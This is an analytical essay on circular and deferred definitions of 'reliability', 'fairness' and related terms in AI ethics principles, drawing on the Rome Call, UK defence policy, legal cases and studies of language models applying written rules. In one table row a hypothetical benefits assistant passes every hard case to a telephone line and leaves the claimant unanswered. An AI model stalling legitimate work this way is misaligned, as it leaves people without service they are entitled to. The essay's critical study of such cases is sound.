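# Defining reliability and similar terms in AI principles without circularity

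## What AI principles say about reliability

The Rome Call for AI Ethics sets out six principles for artificial intelligence. A Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020, and other companies, universities and religious leaders have since joined them. The fifth principle reads in full: "Reliability: AI systems must be able to work reliably." This doesn't explain what reliability is in an AI system, because it defines "reliability" using "reliably". A definition is circular if it uses the term it defines, either directly, as here, or through other terms that lead back to it.

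An AI principle is a short general statement of how AI systems or their makers should behave, usually with no stated test or penalty. Companies, governments, non-profit bodies and at least one church have written such principles. Their readers include executives who decide whether to sign them, engineers who build AI systems, officials who buy those systems, and people who want to know what to expect when a machine handles their affairs. Few of these readers helped draft the principles, so most have to work out what they mean from the wording alone.

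### The Rome Call's clause since 2020

The first signatories of the Rome Call were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of the Pontifical Academy for Life; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, executive vice-president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, director-general of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization; and Paola Pisano, the Italian minister of innovation. According to the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), they wanted to promote a sense of shared responsibility among international organisations, governments, institutions and technology companies. They committed to calling for AI that serves every person and does not have greater profit or the gradual replacement of workers as its sole goal. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a theologian who attended the ceremony, notes in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* that Church leaders led the project but that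 the Call is not an official document of the Academy. It is also not a regulation. RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in AI* (2020), a commentary published the month after the signing, described the hope behind the Call as lending meaning, "if not governance frameworks", to the use of AI.

In his remarks on the day, which appear in Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), Paglia nevertheless said that joining commits companies to an effort that affects their costs and how they develop and distribute products. He also presented the text as a contribution to a common language. Both aims depend on what "reliable" means. A company investing in reliability has to know whether to spend money on people who check the system's answers or on spare servers, and signatories share a language only if they mean the same thing by the word. The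 rest of the Call does not clarify the meaning, because "reliable" and related words occur only in its lists of principles.

The Rome Call's principles appear in two versions. The Pontifical Academy for Life's booklet edition contains the original list and, near the end, a simplified one whose fifth entry is "AI must be reliable". The main page of the Call's website, Rome Call's *The call*, now carries only the simplified list. The two wordings differ slightly in meaning. The original requires only that a system be able to work reliably, which a system could satisfy and still fail to do so in practice, while the simplified version requires it to be reliable. The change is an improvement to that extent, but the principle is still circular. Brevity doesn't explain the circularity, since the responsibility principle gained content in the same simplified list, which adds that someone must always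 take responsibility for what a machine does.

The Rome Call website shows a second change. The older copy of the page, which links to a 2023 mission report, ends with the six principles. The copy with the 2024 report adds a sentence in which the signatories "commit to follow and comply with the above-mentioned principles". The newer text states a firmer duty but still does not define reliability.

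The largest addition to the Rome Call since 2020 is an addendum on generative AI. According to Rome Call's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), Father Paolo Benanti, a professor of the ethics of technology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, presented it in Hiroshima on 9 July 2024, the day before sixteen religious leaders were due to sign the Call. The Vatican's advance notice of the event, *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), said the addendum would become "an integral part" of the Call, so a drafter who quotes the reliability principle today should quote the addendum as well.

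Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* states in its entry on reliability that the social deployment of generative AI, given its social impact, "requires special attention to the reliability and robustness of these systems". Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs or conditions differ from normal. The addition is useful, but it presupposes an answer to the question that the 2020 clause left open, because nobody can check whether a system maintains its performance without knowing which performance is meant. The requirement is also weaker than in 2020, when systems had to be able to work reliably. The addendum requires only that someone, whom the entry does not identify, pay attention to whether they do.

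All this appears in the *Hiroshima Addendum* under the heading "A renewed understanding of principles". For transparency, the *Addendum* adds a fairly definite requirement that users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, but it adds nothing comparable for reliability. The Rome Call has since gained more signatories, including Salesforce and, in June 2025, Qualcomm.

### Four readings of one word

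The most direct criticism of the Rome Call's reliability clause comes from AI and Faith, an association of technologists, ethicists and scholars of religion. For its undated essay *AI and Ethics*, the research director of the association's think tank collected ethical statements from more than 30 other organisations and sorted their contents into over 40 categories. The director then assessed whether the Rome Call was complete and whether its principles were clear and actionable, and found the reliability clause to be perhaps the least informative of the six.

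The author suggests four possible meanings for the clause: that AI systems should work well, that they should not crash, that their recommendations or actions should be consistent, or that they should cause no unintentional harm. It could mean all of these or none, and a reader can't tell from the wording which to include and which to rule out. The essay ends by advising drafters to clarify words that have several meanings and to avoid definitions that refer to themselves.

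The essay is one person's textual analysis, and some of its claims are better supported than others. Anyone can quickly confirm that the clause lacks a definition. The author also warns that principles this abstract "run the risk of being ignored" by the people who build AI systems, but this is a prediction, and the essay doesn't report what Microsoft, IBM or any other signatory did after signing. The four readings are also the author's own suggestions, not the results of a survey of how engineers or lawyers use the word. One of them, "work well", is hardly more definite than "work reliably". Its most definite meaning is correct performance, which is doing what a stated specification requires for a given input. With "work well" defined this way, the four readings are a workable division, because a system can satisfy any one of them and still fail its users.

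Suppose a fictional public benefits office puts an AI assistant on its website. A claimant types in her circumstances, and the assistant looks up her records, works out whether she qualifies for a benefit, tells her the result, and fills in and files the form. The assistant counts as an AI agent because it carries out a task in several steps using tools, here a database and a filing system. The claimant in the table below has irregular part-time earnings and wants help with her rent.

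| Reading of "reliable" | Definition | What it means for the assistant | How the assistant can manage this and still fail the claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct performance | Doing what a stated specification requires for a given input | It reaches the result that the benefit rules give for her earnings and household, and puts the right figures on the form | It rightly finds that she does not qualify for rent support, and its filing of that result also stops a payment she already receives |
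| Crash-freedom | Running without halting, hanging or returning an error, whether or not the output is right | Her session runs to the end and the form goes through | It informs her, promptly and wrongly, that she earns too much |
| Consistency | Giving the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions | She enters the same facts on Monday and on Thursday and gets the same answer | It miscounts irregular earnings in the same way every time |
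| Absence of unintended harm | Causing no damage that neither the maker nor the user of the system meant to cause | She does not lose money, a deadline or her privacy through something the assistant did | It passes every difficult case to a telephone line, does no damage, and leaves her without an answer |

The office would need different people to check each row. Checking for correct performance requires someone who knows the benefit rules, and checking for crashes requires someone who can read the system's logs. A tester who doesn't know the rules could check consistency by running the same claims again. Harm is harder to see from inside the system because it may show up weeks later in a rent account, and someone has to look for it there.

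### Principle, definition, requirement and measure

A defender of the Rome Call could reply that it was never meant to define anything. Brendan Newell, a Microsoft engineer who took part in the company's discussions with the Vatican, takes roughly this view. In an interview that Yuriko Ryan reports in AI and Faith's *Where Faith Meets Code*, he says that the principles are "basic" by design, that they set a direction, and that governments, companies and users have to put them into practice. Labrecque likewise wrote after the signing that the principles still had to be elaborated.

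The defence is fair up to a point, and seeing where it stops takes a distinction between four kinds of statement. A principle expresses an aim in general terms. A definition fixes what a term in the principle means. A requirement is specific enough for someone to find that a given system meets it or breaks it. A measure is whatever that person counts or times, by a set procedure, in order to reach the finding. For the benefits office the four might look like this, with figures that serve only as illustration:

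- Principle: the assistant must be reliable.
- Definition: "reliable" means that the assistant's answers agree with the benefit rules.
- Requirement: its answers agree with the rules on at least 97 of every 100 claims.
- Measure: two experienced caseworkers decide 500 past claims without seeing the assistant's answers, and the office counts how often the assistant reached the same decision.

The Rome Call reasonably omits the last two, because a document that covers every AI system in the world cannot contain a pass mark for a benefits office in one town. Newell is right that this work falls to others. The missing definition is a more serious gap, because everything below it in the list depends on it. If the office read "reliable" as consistency instead, it could keep the figure of 97 in 100, but the figure would then refer to repeated runs of the same claim and would no longer depend on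 the caseworkers' decisions. An organisation that wants to apply the principle therefore has to choose a meaning before it can write a requirement, and the Call gives it no reason to prefer one meaning to another.

The layout of the Call adds to the confusion. Each entry consists of a label, a colon and a sentence, as in a glossary, so a reader naturally takes the sentence for an explanation of the label. The single sentence in the reliability entry states the principle without defining the term.

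A short rule can work without defining its terms if they are defined elsewhere. The essay in AI and Faith gives an example from Jewish law. The Torah forbids work on the sabbath but says little about what counts as work. The Mishnah, the written codification of an older oral tradition, later set out 39 categories of work, and rabbis still issue rulings on how these apply to new technologies. The commandment is as terse as any principle in the Rome Call, but people can follow it because a large body of interpretation explains it. The author allowed that the Call's principles might also have an oral tradition behind them, but noted that nobody had yet codified or shared it.

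AI and Faith says that a definition, wherever it appears, should address a specific audience, and it has in mind the people who build and deploy AI. In practice, at least three kinds of reader have to work from the same definition.

A developer needs a definition of reliability that settles design choices. Suppose the earnings database does not respond while a claimant is waiting. The assistant could stop and display an error, which would make it less reliable if reliability means not crashing. Or it could continue with the figures the claimant typed in and risk a wrong decision. "AI must be reliable" is compatible with both designs. A definition based on correct performance would favour stopping.

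When the benefits office buys an assistant, two suppliers may both promise that theirs is reliable, one meaning that the service rarely goes down and the other that its answers are nearly always right. Both may be honest, but the office cannot rank the offers until it has said which meaning it intends. Until then, it also has little to hold the supplier to if the assistant later disappoints.

An auditor has to judge the assistant from evidence that other people can inspect. The definition must therefore make clear what counts as evidence, and two competent auditors who look at the same material should reach the same conclusion. If they had only the Rome Call's sentence, one could pass the assistant because of its server logs and the other could fail it because of the claims it decided wrongly, without either misreading the principle.

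## Testing whether a definition is circular

The circularity in the Rome Call's reliability clause is easy to find because it fits into one short sentence. In a longer document, the defined term may reappear a page later or under another name. A definition may also avoid the term and still give the reader nothing to check. The four tests below find these faults, and they work best in order because each catches something the earlier ones miss.

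### Substitution

The quickest test is to replace the term with its definition in an ordinary sentence and check whether the term still appears. Standards bodies make this substitution a drafting rule. ISO 704, the international standard on terminology work, has a clause on applying "the substitution principle", and ISO (2022) puts circular definitions first in its list of deficient ones. The specification template at oneM2M, a body that writes standards for connected devices, requires that a definition "can replace the term in context". Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the drafting rules for international standards, contains the same rule.

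Suppose the fictional benefits office writes in its tender, "The assistant must be reliable." The Rome Call defines "reliable" as "able to work reliably." After substitution, the tender reads, "The assistant must be able to work reliably," and the supplier learns nothing new. The definition is directly circular, because anyone who doesn't know what "reliable" means doesn't know what "reliably" means either.

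Two more of the six principles in the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) have the same fault. Under "Responsibility", designers and deployers of AI must proceed "with responsibility and transparency", which repeats the heading and adds only transparency. Under "Security and privacy", systems must "work securely and respect the privacy of users", which repeats both terms and specifies only whose privacy is meant.

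A definition that runs to several sentences should be tested as a whole, because it would be unfair to fail it on its first sentence if a later one avoids the circularity. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) is the policy paper behind five principles for military AI, the last of which is reliability. Military Ethics' *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card produced with the defence laboratory Dstl, reproduces the official definition. Its first sentence requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", which fails because it repeats "reliable". The second requires them to "fulfil their intended design and deployment criteria and perform as expected". Putting that phrase in the tender removes the word "reliable", so the definition passes.

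However, a definition can easily pass the substitution test by using a synonym. Another card in the same set, Military Ethics' *The UK's AI Principles*, paraphrases the principle as a requirement that systems be "dependable", which passes even though it is only another word for "reliable".

### Following the synonyms

The second test deals with substitutes of this kind. The reader looks up how the same document explains each important word in the defining phrase, then does the same for the words in those explanations. The search can end at something a person could observe, at a word that is never explained, or back at the original term. In the last case the circularity is mutual, because the definitions depend on one another.

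The UAE Government's *AI Ethics* (2022), a set of non-binding guidelines, shows how far apart the pieces can lie. Its first principle is "We will make AI systems fair". A sub-clause asks that algorithms avoid "non-operational bias". The chapter of definitions, several pages earlier, explains this as bias that is not a design feature of the system or not important to its stated purpose. For bias itself the drafters borrowed a dictionary definition: inclination or prejudice for or against a person or group, "especially in a way considered to be unfair". The chain therefore runs:

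fair → free of non-operational bias → bias → unfair

A reader who wants to know what "fair" means returns to the same word after three steps. The definition isn't completely circular, because "prejudice against a group" has some meaning without the word "unfair", but the dictionary's qualification doesn't resolve the hard cases. For example, the benefits assistant has to treat people with high and low earnings differently, and whether a given difference in treatment is bias or just an application of the benefit rule depends on whether it is unfair.

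Microsoft's *Explore the reliability & safety principle*, a training page for educators, contains a shorter loop. Reliability and safety are supposed to ensure "consistent, trustworthy outcomes", and in the next paragraph, building trust requires systems to be "reliable and secure". A teacher looking for the meaning of "trustworthy" is therefore led back to "reliable".

The British defence principle has a different problem, because "Reliability" is the name of the whole principle and being reliable is also one of its three parts, alongside being robust and being secure. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates objects to a similar definition, in which Meno explains virtue as the power to attain good things with justice after agreeing that justice is a part of virtue. The training card mostly fixes this by explaining the parts separately. Military Ethics describes reliability as consistent performance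 of intended functions within defined limits, robustness as coping with inputs outside the intended design without catastrophic failure, and security as protection against threats. The first two still overlap, since reliability here extends to "extreme or adverse environments". If the earnings database goes down while the benefits assistant is in use, the outage tests the assistant's reliability if the designers planned for outages, and its robustness if they didn't.

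Definitions of safety and reliability are especially likely to depend on each other. RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), a blog post from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, gives a version of the ministry's reliability principle that adds "safe" to the list of qualities. An engineer applying that version has to know what safety is, and if she defines it as working reliably, her definition is circular. She can avoid this by defining safety in terms of harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends such a conception, under which AI safety covers all efforts to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems. An official can observe lost rent money without having any view about reliability. However, the paper's conception is broad enough to include bias, misinformation and privacy, so a safety clause based on it would duplicate entries in a list like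 the Rome Call's, which already covers impartiality and privacy.

Tracing a principle's terms through the rest of the document can also turn up content that a quick reading misses. The Rome Call's transparency principle requires systems to be "explainable", and AI and Faith objected that this word needs explaining too. The Call's earlier section on rights partly explains it, asking that systems offer people information on the logic behind the algorithms that make decisions, and that their purpose and objectives be understandable. The impartiality principle calls for avoiding bias without defining it, but the section on ethics borrows a list from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of grounds on which algorithms must not discriminate, including race, sex, language, religion and property. Anyone testing a principle should therefore search the whole document, although the Rome Call contains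 no such explanation of reliability.

### Looking for deferred definitions

Some definitions aren't circular but still can't be applied, because they depend on a standard that nobody has stated. The usual signs are the words "intended", "expected", "appropriate", "acceptable" and "suitable". When one of them appears, it helps to ask who wrote down the standard it refers to, and where.

The British defence definition has four of these words in two sentences. Systems must be "suitably" reliable, fulfil their "intended" criteria and perform "as expected" within "acceptable" parameters. The benefits office's supplier may intend the assistant to close as many enquiries as possible, while the office intends it to get claims right. A pass rate that is acceptable to a finance director may not be acceptable to a claimant. "Expected" is the worst of the four because it can mean either what people are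 entitled to or what they predict. Once staff know that the assistant miscounts irregular earnings, they predict that it will keep doing so, and in that sense it performs as expected when it does.

Microsoft's page requires tools to "operate as intended" and to "respond appropriately to unexpected situations". If the earnings database fails, a tool could stop with an error message or continue with the claimant's own figures, and either response could count as appropriate.

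Deferring part of a definition can give a lot of power to whoever fills it in. The UAE guidelines prohibit bias unless it is a design feature and important to the system's "stated purpose". If the office stated that its assistant's purpose was to keep spending down, a built-in tendency to refuse people with irregular earnings could meet both conditions. The fairness principle would then permit something most readers would think it forbids.

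Deferral can still be reasonable, because a ministry that buys both logistics software and targeting systems can't set the same performance figure for both. A written purpose with stated conditions and thresholds gives "as intended" its content, provided somebody has a duty to write it. In the British case, that duty rests on JSP 936, the ministry's policy on dependable AI. Military Ethics' *Measuring Reliability* explains that "suitably" calls for performance thresholds that weigh operational needs against the consequences of failure. Under the card on the definition of reliability, developers are to set metrics, test against them and produce evidence, though both cards are training material meant to start discussions. Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025), a record of parliamentary questions, quotes the minister Luke Pollard's answer of October 2025 that JSP 936 obliges every use of AI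 in defence to address safety, ethical and legal considerations in line with the five principles of 2022. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) also presents those principles as its policy approach, so the wording is still in use.

The UAE guidelines go further for fairness. They acknowledge that the word has many definitions and advise each organisation to document the one it chooses for its setting and why. This makes clear who should write the missing definition and lets a later reviewer examine the definition and the reasons for it.

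A deferred definition is usually better than a circular one because the reader at least knows what to look for next. After reading that a reliable system works "as intended", the reader can look for a statement of intentions. The word "reliably" in the same place leaves it unclear whether to look for a specification, a server log or a record of financial losses.

### Describing a system that breaks the principle

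The last test is to describe a system that would break the principle. The description may not use the term being defined or a synonym, so "an assistant that can't be depended on" doesn't count. A second reader who has only the document must also agree that the system breaks the principle. If nobody can produce such a description, the principle is empty.

The Rome Call's reliability clause comes very close to that. Readers who take "reliable" in different senses would disagree about whether the clause excludes an assistant that gives correct answers but crashes during every third session, like the two auditors in the earlier example. They would agree that it excludes an assistant that is faulty in every sense, one that crashes, gets the rules wrong, contradicts itself from day to day and costs claimants money. But no office would have bought that assistant anyway, so the clause doesn't change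 what anyone does. The word "able" in the 2020 wording weakens even that exclusion.

The phrase "in principle" similarly weakens the transparency clause. On the day of the signing, Fortune (2020) contrasted that clause with the fact that some of the most effective machine-learning algorithms are very hard for people to interpret. Such an algorithm might not break the principle, since its maker can always say that an expert with enough time could explain it. The shorter wording now on the Rome Call website requires systems to be "understandable to all". This is much easier to break, perhaps too easy, because one claimant who doesn't understand the assistant is enough.

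Microsoft's page has the same weakness in one place. After the deferrals in its opening sentence, it explains reliability as the ability to recover from problems and being "always available for users". The availability clause has content, since an assistant that is down for ten minutes violates it, but no online service has ever met it. The test therefore finds clauses that are impossible to meet as well as those that are impossible to violate.

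Sometimes the drafters supply the description themselves. The UAE guidelines illustrate fairness with a tool that screens job applicants. Its makers trained it on the records of a company's employees, most of whom share one ethnic background, and it learned to sort applicants by name and nationality. A developer can learn from this example at least one thing that the principle forbids, despite the problem with its definition of bias.

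### Results for nine principles

The table applies the four tests to the 2020 wording of the Rome Call's six principles and to the three other principles discussed above. The last column describes versions of the fictional benefits assistant.

| Principle | 1. Does the term survive substitution? | 2. Where do the other words lead? | 3. What remains for someone else to write? | 4. An assistant that breaks it |
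|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Call, transparency | No | To the section on rights: information on the logic behind decisions | How much explanation, and for whom | It refuses rent support and nobody can find out why, though "in principle" gives the supplier a defence |
| Rome Call, inclusion | No | To "benefit" and "best possible conditions", which nobody defines | Which needs count | Its designers never considered claimants who cannot read a screen |
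| Rome Call, responsibility | Yes | To transparency, whose own entry concerns systems and not people | What a responsible designer does | Its supplier hides known errors, which breaks the half about transparency; nothing definite breaks the other half |
| Rome Call, impartiality | No | To "bias", and from there to the list of grounds in the section on ethics | Which differences in treatment count as bias | It refuses more claims from speakers of one language when the facts are the same |
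| Rome Call, reliability | Yes | Nowhere | The whole meaning | Only one that fails on all four readings at once |
| Rome Call, security and privacy | Yes, both terms | To "robust digital security measures" in the section on rights | Which attacks it must withstand, and which data are private | It shows one claimant another claimant's file; for security there is no clear case |
| UK Ministry of Defence, reliability (as given by Military Ethics) | Yes in the first sentence, no in the second | To reliability again, as one of three parts of itself | The intended criteria, the expected performance and the acceptable limits | None until someone writes the criteria, and then any that misses them |
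| Microsoft, reliability and safety | No | From "trustworthy" back to "reliable" | What is intended, and which responses are appropriate | It is down for ten minutes |
| UAE Government, fairness | Yes | Through "bias" to "unfair" | The organisation's own definition of fairness | It learns from past decisions to refuse people with certain names |

Three of the Rome Call's six principles repeat their own terms in the 2020 wording. In the shorter list on the website, reliability and security still do. The third, responsibility, now has the heading "Accountability" and requires that someone always take responsibility for what a machine does. This wording does poorly on the second test, because accountability and responsibility are near-synonyms, but well on the fourth, because an assistant whose supplier and buyer each blame the other for a wrong refusal clearly breaks the principle. The UAE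 principle also combines circular wording with a violation that can be described. Circular wording is therefore a reason to examine a principle more closely, but it doesn't settle whether people can use it.

### When circularity does no harm

Logicians and philosophers have studied circular definitions that work. The most familiar are recursive definitions, which use the term they define but also include a base case that doesn't depend on it. A benefits office might define a household as the claimant together with anyone who regularly shares meals with a member of the household. A caseworker can apply this definition even though it contains the word "household". She starts with the claimant, adds the partner who eats with him, then adds the partner's mother, who eats with the partner, and stops when there is nobody left to add. Without the words "the claimant together with", the definition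 would no longer pick out one household, because an empty household would satisfy it and so would the family next door.

The Rome Call's clause has no base case. The UAE guidelines have one, but it is in the process they set out for defining fairness. They ask that this process "itself is fair", which alone could lead to an endless regress, but they add that under-represented groups should take part in the discussion. A reviewer can check whether those groups took part without first knowing what fairness is.

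Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed a more general account in *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1993). The standard theory of definition requires that a reader always be able to eliminate a defined term by replacing it with its definition (the substitution test). Gupta and Belnap drop this requirement and hold that a circular definition does have a meaning, which is a rule for improving hypotheses about which things the term applies to. One starts with any hypothesis *H*₀, uses the definition to work out a new hypothesis *H*₁, and repeats the step.

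Imagine three blue blocks in a row, *a*, *b* and *c* from left to right, and call a block a "leader" if it is blue and stands to the left of a leader. The rule of revision is then:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = the blue blocks that have a member of *H*ₙ somewhere to their right

If we start by guessing that all three are leaders, the successive hypotheses are {*a*, *b*, *c*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*a*}, and then the empty set, which further revision doesn't change. Every other starting guess also ends at the empty set. So although the definition is circular, it still determines that this row has no leaders.

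Now take "a system is reliable if it works reliably", and treat the two phrases as equivalent. The rule of revision becomes:

*H*ₙ₊₁ = *H*ₙ

Whether the office starts by assuming that the assistant is reliable or that it is not, the definition confirms the assumption. The sentence "This sentence is true" behaves the same way, causing no contradiction whether one takes it as true or as false. By contrast, the truth value of "This sentence is not true" changes at every step. One therefore cannot use revision theory to defend the Rome Call's clause. The theory shows that some circular definitions carry information, but applying its method to this one only returns the reader's starting assumption.

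Lloyd Humberstone's *Two Types of Circularity* (1997) is closer to what a drafter needs. He separated definitions that merely contain the term being defined from those where finding out whether the definition applies requires first finding out whether the term does. Only the second kind is useless for deciding cases. John Burgess replied in *When Is Circularity in Definitions Benign?* (2008) that this test is too demanding because it condemns some circular definitions, such as those of colour words, that are generally thought harmless. Both Humberstone and Burgess look at how people actually establish that a term applies.

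The office could use that idea directly. Suppose it calls the assistant reliable if at least nine of ten experienced caseworkers, after working beside it for a month, say in a survey that it is reliable. This definition fails the substitution test, but the office can still apply it and check the result by counting the answers, without having formed its own opinion. It would be a poor rule for other reasons, including that the caseworkers may each mean something different by "reliable."

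### Definitions and exhortations

One could object that none of these tests apply to a heading with a sentence under it, because it is an instruction rather than a definition. The grammar supports this. Under the oneM2M template, a definition may not contain a requirement, and "AI systems must be able to work reliably" is phrased as one. "Honesty: be honest" is circular in the same way, but it is still a reasonable thing to tell a child.

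That exhortation works because the child already knows what honesty is, at least in the cases that come up. Similarly, "Be reliable" works on a new employee because she knows it means turning up on time and doing what she said she would do. The word has no such shared meaning when applied to software, so an engineer urged to make the assistant reliable would have to choose between at least four things to do.

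The reply also understates how much the 2020 text defines. In the sentence that introduces the six principles, the sponsors commit to promoting "algor-ethics", explained as the ethical use of AI "as defined by the following principles". The principles therefore define ethical AI, and reliability is one of them. Even if the Pontifical Academy for Life never set out to define reliability, one of the six parts of its definition of ethical AI has no content of its own.

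The reply succeeds against the first test. An exhortation may repeat its heading, as the UAE's "We will make AI systems fair" does, and the repetition does little harm there because pages of guidance follow. But the reply fails against the fourth test, which applies to any sentence that people promise to obey. The signatories of the Rome Call have committed themselves to comply with its principles. Whether "AI must be reliable" is a definition, a requirement or an appeal, they can't comply with it unless some conduct would count as breaking it.

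## What happens when an undefined term has to be applied

People who have signed a principle with an undefined term still have to act on it. If the fictional benefits office signed a contract that repeated the Rome Call's wording and required the assistant to be "able to work reliably", it would have to apply that requirement without a definition of "reliably".

An empty principle doesn't favour any design over another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), which examines how people and models apply written principles when they compare a language model's responses, calls principles "indifferent" between two responses if they give no reason to prefer either. Whoever has to choose then has "unconstrained" discretion.

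The supplier still has to build something, so its engineers give the word a meaning. They already monitor their servers, as they do for every product, and they take "reliable" to mean available, or able to respond nearly all the time. The caseworkers, who handle appeals against wrong decisions, take it to mean correct. Nobody need be acting in bad faith. When several meanings are possible, a busy reader will probably choose the one that current practice already meets, because it requires the least work.

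A year later the office complains that the assistant miscounts irregular earnings, and the supplier produces its server records. The promise has not changed how the supplier works, and although the office can prove the miscounting, it cannot prove a breach, because the clause gives no reason to prefer the office's reading to the supplier's.

The first of these steps follows from the wording alone. The others are claims about how readers behave, and the evidence on them comes from a pension dispute, experiments with language models and a survey of software developers.

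### A circular definition in the US Supreme Court

Robert Darden sold insurance for Nationwide Mutual from 1962 to 1980 under a contract that enrolled him in a retirement plan. He would lose the benefits if, within a year of leaving, he sold for competitors within 25 miles of his office. A month after Nationwide ended the contract, he was selling for competitors from that same office, and the company refused to pay. Darden sued under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), arguing that Nationwide could no longer take the benefits away. He could win only if he had been Nationwide's employee, but the Act defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer".

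The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *Robert T. Darden v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (1992) recounts how the lower courts decided whether Darden was an employee under ERISA. The trial court first applied the criteria that judges had long used to distinguish employees from independent contractors. It found that he wasn't an employee, because he set his own hours, paid for his office, hired his own clerks and worked on commission. In 1986 the appeals court, which thought those criteria conflicted with ERISA's purposes, replaced them with its own test. The new test depended on whether the company had led Darden to expect a pension, whether he had relied on that expectation, and whether he had lacked the bargaining power to get better terms. The trial court applied this test and found that Darden, under the same contract, was an employee.

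The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in March 1992. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice David Souter wrote that ERISA's definition "is completely circular, and explains nothing". The Court found no other guidance in the Act, so it presumed that Congress had meant the word in its common-law sense, the one judges have developed through past decisions. The test it adopted has thirteen factors, including the hiring party's right to control how the work is done, who supplies the tools, the method of payment and the tax treatment. A court must weigh all of them, and none is decisive.

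Souter also found that the test the appeals court had devised to repair ERISA's circular definition of "employee" was itself circular. The court asked what pension Darden could expect but disregarded the clause in his contract that limited it, because it reasoned that ERISA was supposed to outlaw such clauses. His expectation therefore depended on whether ERISA protected him, which depended on whether he was an employee.

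The case supports the claim that readers of an empty definition bring in a meaning from elsewhere, and it shows that the meaning they choose can decide the outcome. Predictably, the company favoured the meaning under which it had done nothing wrong, and the agent favoured the opposite, although litigants also favour readings that help them when the words are clear.

The circular definition of "employee" didn't stop the courts from ruling in Darden's case, though. The term had a long history of case law behind it, and the Supreme Court had the power to impose one reading on both parties. A voluntary AI principle has neither advantage. Even with both, the process was slow. Darden sued in 1983, and in July 1992 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to decide again whether he had been an employee. By then only one of his two retirement programmes was still in dispute, and the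 answer would decide whether he got $120 a month from it for life.

In a later case, *Clackamas* (also on FindLaw), the Supreme Court went back to *Darden* for guidance in settling a conflict among appeals courts over whether a shareholder-director of a professional corporation could be an employee. Vacca (2019), in *Uncertainty in Employee Status Across Federal Law*, describes a general pattern in which Congress left "employee" undefined in several important statutes or defined it circularly, and the courts had to fill the gap.

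### Written rules for language models

Companies train large language models partly on written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model criticises and revises its own responses using these principles. A model also judges which of two responses fits a principle better, and those judgments guide further training. Because models apply the principles, researchers can have several models apply the same one thousands of times and count how often they disagree.

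He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rewrote each as a statement of what a response must do. Five openly available models then judged whether responses from real conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them.

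The differences were systematic. The researchers also asked each model to read the rules narrowly and then broadly, and looked at the conversations where this reversed the verdict. Without any instruction, the models mostly gave the verdict of the broad reading, but how often they did so depended on the model and the rule. Each model was therefore applying a way of reading that the rule didn't specify. For the five most disputed rules, the models usually disagreed less when they all received the same instruction on how to read, one of twelve that the researchers had adapted from legal interpretation.

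A reader can also choose a meaning for an undefined term without showing that they have done so. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses an American insurance case that turned on whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". A language model gave an unqualified yes, or an unqualified no when the prompt changed, with a tidy explanation that didn't mention the competing readings. If an office lets a model check its suppliers' compliance, a confident verdict on "reliable" may hide a choice of meaning that nobody made deliberately.

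He and colleagues went on to test whether clearer wording helps. They used a single judge model, which read each rule in twelve different ways, and measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the share of the twelve readings that reach verdict *y*. If the verdict is yes or no, entropy is 0 when all twelve agree and 1 when they split evenly, and a single dissenter gives about 0.41. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that reduced disagreement. They then tried the results on 5,000 fresh conversations. Average entropy for five contested rules fell from between 0.265 and 0.413 to between 0.016 and 0.096. Three of the five were:

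| Original: the response must… | Entropy | Revised: the response must… | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment | 0.265 | not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity | 0.016 |

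The first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a prohibition on promoting it. Readers can argue about whether a conversation about a spreadsheet fails the duty, but it plainly doesn't violate the prohibition. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, even though a response that doesn't mention torture now passes easily.

The other two revisions should worry a drafter more. They still don't identify which risks count or how to establish that a response reduces them, yet the twelve readings almost always agree. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments can differ from what the rulemaker intended. Readers will also agree about a rule that nearly everything passes, so agreement alone doesn't show that a rule has content.

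In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied a much longer text, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as a request for a one-paragraph promise to a company's board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve costs. Twelve models answered, and another model graded each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favoured each value. Three models from different companies then judged whether answers by five OpenAI models complied with the full Spec.

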